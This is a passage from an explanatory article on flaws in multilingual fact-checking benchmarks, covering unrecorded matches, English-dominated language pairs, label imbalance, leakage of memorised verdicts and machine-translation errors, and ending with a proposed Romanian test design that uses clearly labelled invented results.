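|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Maldita.es | Maldita.es | Maldita.es |
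| Polish | Lead Stories | Lead Stories | Lead Stories |
| Turkish | Full Fact | Lead Stories | Full Fact |
| Thai | Full Fact | Japan Fact-check Center | None |
| Korean | Lead Stories | None | None |

System A found a useful fact-check for four of the five posts, so its true success@10 is 0.80. But only two of those fact-checks are recorded in the benchmark, so its benchmark score is 0.40. System B found useful fact-checks for three posts, all of them recorded, so its true score and benchmark score are both 0.60, and the benchmark wrongly ranks it above System A.

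Something similar happened with the 87 posts:

| Method | Success@10 with recorded matches | Success@10 after judging by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5-Large, translations | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| BM25, translations | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| BM25, originals | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| MPNet, originals | 0.51 | 0.70 |

BM25's lead over MPNet shrank from nine points to one on the original texts. Each score has a margin of error of five to ten points, but Pikuliak and colleagues also conclude that the recorded matches favour BM25. BM25 matches words, and fact-checkers may tend to reuse the wording of the posts they link.

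Peng and colleagues later added 3,351 pairs by following shared links. If two posts both link to Full Fact's article and one of them also links to Lead Stories' article, this method pairs the other post with the Lead Stories article too. It takes almost no effort, but it can add a wrong pair when a post makes two separate claims. If the ratio in the 87 posts held for the whole dataset, about 200,000 pairs would be missing, and the additions would cover less than 2 percent of them.

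Judging results by hand works better. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, had six people judge 16,000 pairs, but all the pairs came from the top results of one model, Multilingual E5, so any correct match that E5 missed is still unrecorded. Researchers can reduce this bias by collecting results from several different systems before anyone judges them. When a new system returns a pair that nobody has judged, someone should check it before counting it as an error.

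### English on one side of nearly every pair

For the mixed-language track of the SemEval-2025 competition, adding up the test breakdown that Peng and colleagues published gives these totals:

| Languages of the post and the claim | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same language | 1,923 | 36.1% |
| Hindi post, English claim | 2,337 | 43.9% |
| Other pairs with English on one side | 972 | 18.3% |
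| Two different languages, neither of them English | 90 | 1.7% |
| Total | 5,322 | 100% |

More than a third of the pairs are in a single language. English is on one side of 97 percent of the rest, partly because fact-checkers in South Asia often write in English about posts in local languages.

For Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Chinese posts, every correct claim in the test is in English. These posts account for 2,714 pairs, or 51 percent of the total. The organisers added same-language pairs as a safeguard, but none are in these four languages. A program could therefore raise its score by ignoring every non-English claim when it receives a Hindi post.

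The track's scores barely reflect how well a system searches between two languages other than English. A system that failed on all 90 pairs without English would lose at most 90 of the 4,000 posts, or 2.25 points. The test has no Thai post paired with a Spanish fact-check, the match a Thai fact-checker would have needed for the Madrid video.

The winner's score of 0.859 also includes same-language matches. If it found 95 percent of those, and posts were spread across the languages roughly as pairs were, it would have needed to find only about 81 percent of the cross-language matches to reach that score.

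Organisers could report a separate score for each language pair, along with the number of posts behind it. Many of those counts would be tiny for now; for example, the test has only one Polish post with a Portuguese claim. But the inspection of 87 posts suggests that there are plenty of matches that don't involve English, and that people could find them by judging search results.

### Why Thai and English scores aren't comparable

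In the competition's same-language track, a system searched 583 claims for a Thai post and 145,287 for an English one. If only one claim were correct, ten random picks would include it 1.7 percent of the time in Thai and 0.007 percent in English.

A good system faces the same problem. Suppose there is a small chance, *q*, that a wrong claim gets a higher score than the correct one. Then:

expected number of wrong claims ranked above the correct one = *q* × (number of claims − 1)

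If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of wrong claims ranked above the correct one is 0.06 in Thai and 14.5 in English. The correct claim would nearly always come first in Thai and usually miss the first ten in English, even though the system is equally good at telling two claims apart in both languages.

Pikuliak and colleagues tested how the size of the fact-check collection affects the comparison between methods. They took 100 pairs from each of seven languages with many fact-checks and searched for the matches among 100 fact-checks, then added random ones until there were 2,100. On the original texts, BM25 improved relative to MPNet as the collection grew, most clearly in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They think MPNet gives high scores to too many irrelevant claims, which does more harm in a large collection. They found no such pattern on English translations. The largest collection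 they tested was far smaller than the full English one, so the effect there could be larger.

A test in a small language may produce a different winner from a test in a large one, or no winner at all. In Malay, with 93 posts and 686 claims, all seven of the competition's top teams scored 1.000. The overall score was a plain average across ten languages, so each Malay post counted more than five times as much as each English one.

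Scores also depend on what the other claims in the collection are about. When the post and the fact-check were in the same language, GTR-T5-Large found 72 percent of the matches about Covid-19 and 83 percent of the rest. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that the correct claim was hard to pick out among thousands of similar ones about the pandemic.

The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of claims for every language, always including the correct ones, and to average the scores over several random draws. But a random sample of English claims will contain few that closely resemble the correct one, so this test is easier than a real search. It is best to report its score beside the score for the full collection.

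Even then, some differences between languages would come from the posts themselves. When Vykopal and colleagues had language models judge whether fact-checks were relevant to posts, the differences remained after all the data was translated into English.

### Claims made in pictures and videos

In a random sample of 100 MultiClaim pairs, Pikuliak and colleagues found 13 where the text alone didn't contain the fact-checked claim. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 8 and 21 percent. Peng and colleagues put it at roughly 15 percent.

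The competition's winner scored 96 percent within a language, although this might seem to limit text-only systems to about 85 or 87 percent. The newer test posts may include fewer such cases. Systems can also find some of these fact-checks through shared names. A post with the Madrid video and the caption "France, this week" might bring up the right fact-check, but it could equally bring up one about a different video of the riots, so finding the right one is poor evidence that the system identified the claim.

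Altered pictures and videos are harder to match. GTR-T5-Large found 73 percent of the matches for posts that fact-checkers had rated as altered, compared with 82 percent for posts rated false. Benchmark makers could mark the pairs that can't be matched without a picture and report scores for them separately, or supply the pictures to systems that can use them.

### Turning many verdicts into one scale

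Tests that require a verdict have another problem, because fact-checkers use different rating scales. Some use "true" and "false", and others use "half true", "legend" or "three Pinocchios". Anyone who combines their work has to decide which ratings mean the same thing.

Those decisions differ between datasets. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025) reports that X-Fact has 31,189 claims in 25 languages and seven labels, including "complicated/hard to categorize" and "other". Saju and colleagues started from X-Fact's list of equivalent ratings but used five labels. They changed "pants on fire!" to "false" and "half-true" to "partly false/misleading". The second change groups claims that are half wrong with claims that are accurate but omit something important.

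*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 25,000 claims in 54 languages, scores four properties separately from −1 to 1: whether a picture or video is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the text is true, and whether it omits crucial context. The overall score is the lowest of the last three. The Madrid video would score high on authenticity but low on context, so its overall score would be close to −1.

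They grade a system by its squared error:

error = (predicted score − recorded score)²

If the recorded score is −1, the squared error is 0.04 for a prediction of −0.8, 1 for a prediction of 0 (meaning "don't know"), and 4 for a prediction of 1. Squared error treats a cautious answer more fairly than a count of exact matches does. Four language models produce the recorded scores by reading the fact-checks. Human checks agreed closely with these scores, but a model related to one of the four could still have a small advantage.

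### When "false" is nearly always the right answer

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so a program can score well by labeling every claim false. *VeriTaS* found that only about 0.3 percent of ClaimReview records yield a claim that is accurate as presented. In the French data of *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), AFP Factuel, the French fact-checking site of the news agency AFP, supplied roughly 2,050 false claims and about nine true ones.

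*A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) used a sample of 1,000 MultiClaim posts, of which 880 were false, 55 true and 65 unverifiable. A program that called every post false would be right 88 percent of the time. Such imbalance can also make a program look better in one language than in another. In the data that Shah used, a program that always answered "refuted" would be right for 95 percent of the English claims and 57 percent of the German ones.

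Macro F1 largely solves this problem by giving each label equal weight. For the constant answer on the 1,000 posts:

macro F1 = (F1 for false + F1 for true + F1 for unverifiable) / 3 = (0.94 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.31

In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) chose macro F1 and separate scores for each label to evaluate entries in their competition on claims about numbers and dates. Every report of accuracy should also give the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, which takes a minute to calculate.

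### Language as a clue to the verdict

When all the claims in one language are false, as the Arabic claims in *M4FC* are, a classifier can learn to judge a claim by its language. The imbalance arises because many fact-checkers who work in languages other than English never write about true claims. *M4FC* therefore warns against training on the multilingual part of its dataset.

They also had GPT-4o write true captions for some of the pictures to make a balanced version, in which each language has both labels. But the new captions average 109 characters, compared with 77 for real claims, and contain more names. A classifier could learn that long captions are true, so the makers advise against training on this version too. In English, two models' scores on the balanced and unbalanced versions differed by at most three points, which suggests that the extra captions do little harm if researchers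 use them only for testing.

*VeriTaS* balances its data by rewriting false claims into accurate ones. Language models then check whether anyone would plausibly share each rewritten claim, and they rejected 23 percent.

Researchers can check for such clues by training a simple classifier on only each claim's language, length and number of names. If the classifier does clearly better than always giving the same answer, the benchmark contains a shortcut, and a more powerful model will probably learn it too.

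### How answers leak into a test

Leakage means that a system has information about the answers that it wouldn't have in real use. In claim retrieval, this can happen when a fact-checker copies the wording of a post into the summary of its claim. The system then has to match the post with a partial copy of its own text.

Pikuliak and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing posts older than their fact-check with newer ones, since a fact-checker can't quote a post that doesn't exist yet. GTR-T5-Large's success@10 was 80.02 percent for one group and 80.04 percent for the other. This is reassuring, but a newer post may be a word-for-word copy of an older one that the fact-checker did quote, so the comparison could miss some leakage. The researchers know of at least a few cases in the data.

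A story can also appear in the training data in one language and in the test data in another, as probably happened with CrossFake. Random splitting makes this likely. In *MultiClaimNet*, which grouped claims from the same collection, about 42 percent of claims had at least one match. If 80 percent of the claims went into training at random, at least a third of the test claims (0.80 × 42 percent) would have a match in the training data.

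Splitting by date helps, and *M4FC* uses only its newest claims for testing. But old stories return, sometimes months later in a new language. Grouping the claims by story first and keeping each group on one side of the split is safer.

Language models are harder to evaluate because they may have read the published verdicts during training. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this with AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real English claims. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, then removed the names from the claims and asked again.

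| Method | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | True claims recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original claims | 71.0 | 0.640 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, names removed | 67.8 | 0.502 | 13.1 |
| Answering "refuted" every time | 67.9 | 0.405 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by only three points, but the model correctly identified far fewer of the true claims. Lu and Setiawan conclude that it had been relying on memorised outcomes. Some of the drop, though, came from software errors that made claims impossible to judge. For example, the software mistook Covid-19 for a person's name, so the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against it became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine against some person. But a control model that predated the outcomes changed in the opposite direction, which supports the idea that memorisation played a part.

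Searching the web adds another source of leakage. When Lu and Setiawan allowed evidence published after the claim, accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 6.3 points, from 78.2 to 84.4 percent (the figures are rounded). They attribute 3.1 points of the gain to hindsight. The rest arose because the stricter version also excluded pages they couldn't date, which left the model with less evidence. On QuanTemp++, another benchmark, late evidence made almost no difference because there was so little of it.

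Removing fact-checkers' own websites from the evidence doesn't fully prevent their verdicts from leaking into it, because other sites repeat them. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found leaked evidence for 69.7 percent of the false claims in MultiFC, an older dataset. In one example, the verdict had spread to Pinterest.

The best remedy for memorised verdicts is to test on new claims. *VeriTaS* adds claims every quarter, with updates promised until at least the end of 2028. It reports that models did worse on claims from after their training data ended, as expected if they had remembered older verdicts. However, the later claims may also have been harder, and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern in the test by Saju and colleagues. Recent claims are still preferable, because a high score on them can't come from remembering the verdict.

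### Errors in translated tests

Many multilingual benchmarks are machine translations of English ones. This gives every language the same questions, but a translation error can change a question while the recorded answer stays the same.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied this in general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, which DeepL had translated from English into 20 European languages. In each of these examples, a model got the English question right and the translated one wrong:

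| Language | English | Translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wrong | Faux | A moral judgement became a factual one |
| Danish | Shorter distance | Kortere tid (shorter time) | A question about stopping distance became one about stopping time |
| Slovenian | Feet, cubic feet | Metres, cubic metres | The calculation no longer works |

They looked at 651 translated questions and the answers of eight models. To separate translation errors from other causes, they estimated the chance of a correct answer like this:

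P(correct) = σ(b₁T + b₂S + b₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English question was already faulty, and E is 1 if the model got the English question right. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model. b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure the influence of each factor, and σ turns the total into a probability.

The English questions needed their own term because some were already odd before translation. One had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the error.

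A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions that the model being tested had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, whose markings agreed best with those of professional translators, found an error in 63 percent of the translated cases. Given the 6.8-point drop estimated from its markings, translation errors lowered the average score by about 4.3 points.

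These figures are approximate. Even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with the professionals on where the errors were, and questions that are hard to translate may also be harder to answer for other reasons.

When Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the models would score without translation errors, the ranking of the models barely changed. A translated test may thus be good enough for choosing a model. It is riskier for comparing languages, because models will seem to understand a language less well if its version of the test has more translation errors.

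Fact-checking benchmarks are also built by machine-translating English claims. *Poly-FEVER* (2025) used Google Translate to put claims into ten other languages. It chose Google after reviewing samples from several systems, including one where DeepL produced the equivalent of "Book by him read" for "The book was read by him". *XFEVER* (2023) used DeepL and gave each translated claim the label of the English original. If a translation loses a "not", a model that judges the translated sentence correctly is marked wrong.

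### A test that separates translation loss from model weakness

*XFEVER* also includes 600 pairs of claims and evidence that professionals translated, which allows a comparison between human and machine translation. But all of its claims began in English. To find out how much a translate-first approach loses, researchers need claims that began in another language. A test for Romanian could work like this:

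1. Fact-checkers select 600 claims from Romanian posts, half of them true and half false, all newer than the model's training data. No two are about the same story. They will probably have to check extra posts to find enough true ones.
2. They collect evidence for each claim, leaving out fact-checks and anything published after the claim.
3. Professional translators put the claims and evidence into English, and a second translator confirms that each claim still has the same truth conditions.
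4. A machine translation system translates the same Romanian texts.
5. The model judges all three versions separately, with the same instructions.

The results give two differences:

translation loss = accuracy on human translations − accuracy on machine translations

language weakness = accuracy on human translations − accuracy on originals

Here are some invented results:

| Version | Correct out of 600 | Accuracy |
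|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 504 | 84% |
| Machine translation | 456 | 76% |
| Romanian original | 396 | 66% |

The model scored 8 points lower on machine translations than on human English translations, and 18 points lower on the original Romanian. Machine-translating the claims first is therefore better than using the original, by 10 points. The 16 percent of claims that the model got wrong in human translation need another explanation, such as poor evidence, a wrong label or missing background on Romanian affairs.

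Using the same claims also makes the differences easier to test. Suppose the model was right only with the human translation for 78 claims, and right only with the machine translation for 30. The usual test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (78 − 30) / √(78 + 30) = 4.6

Anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The translation loss is probably between 5 and 11 points.

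Bilingual reviewers should then mark the critical errors in the machine translations. If the lost answers are mostly on claims with these errors, better translation would recover them. If they are just as common on accurately translated claims, the cause is more likely to be clumsy wording or random variation in the model's answers.

Human translators also tend to tidy up spelling and slang, which could make the English version easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the language. Researchers could measure this effect by having the model also judge a fourth version, in which a Romanian editor has corrected the original posts without changing their claims.

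The same design works for claim retrieval if every version of a post is used to search the same archive and people judge the first ten results by hand. The archive needs matching fact-checks in several languages. If they were all in English, posts translated into English would have an advantage just from being in the same language.
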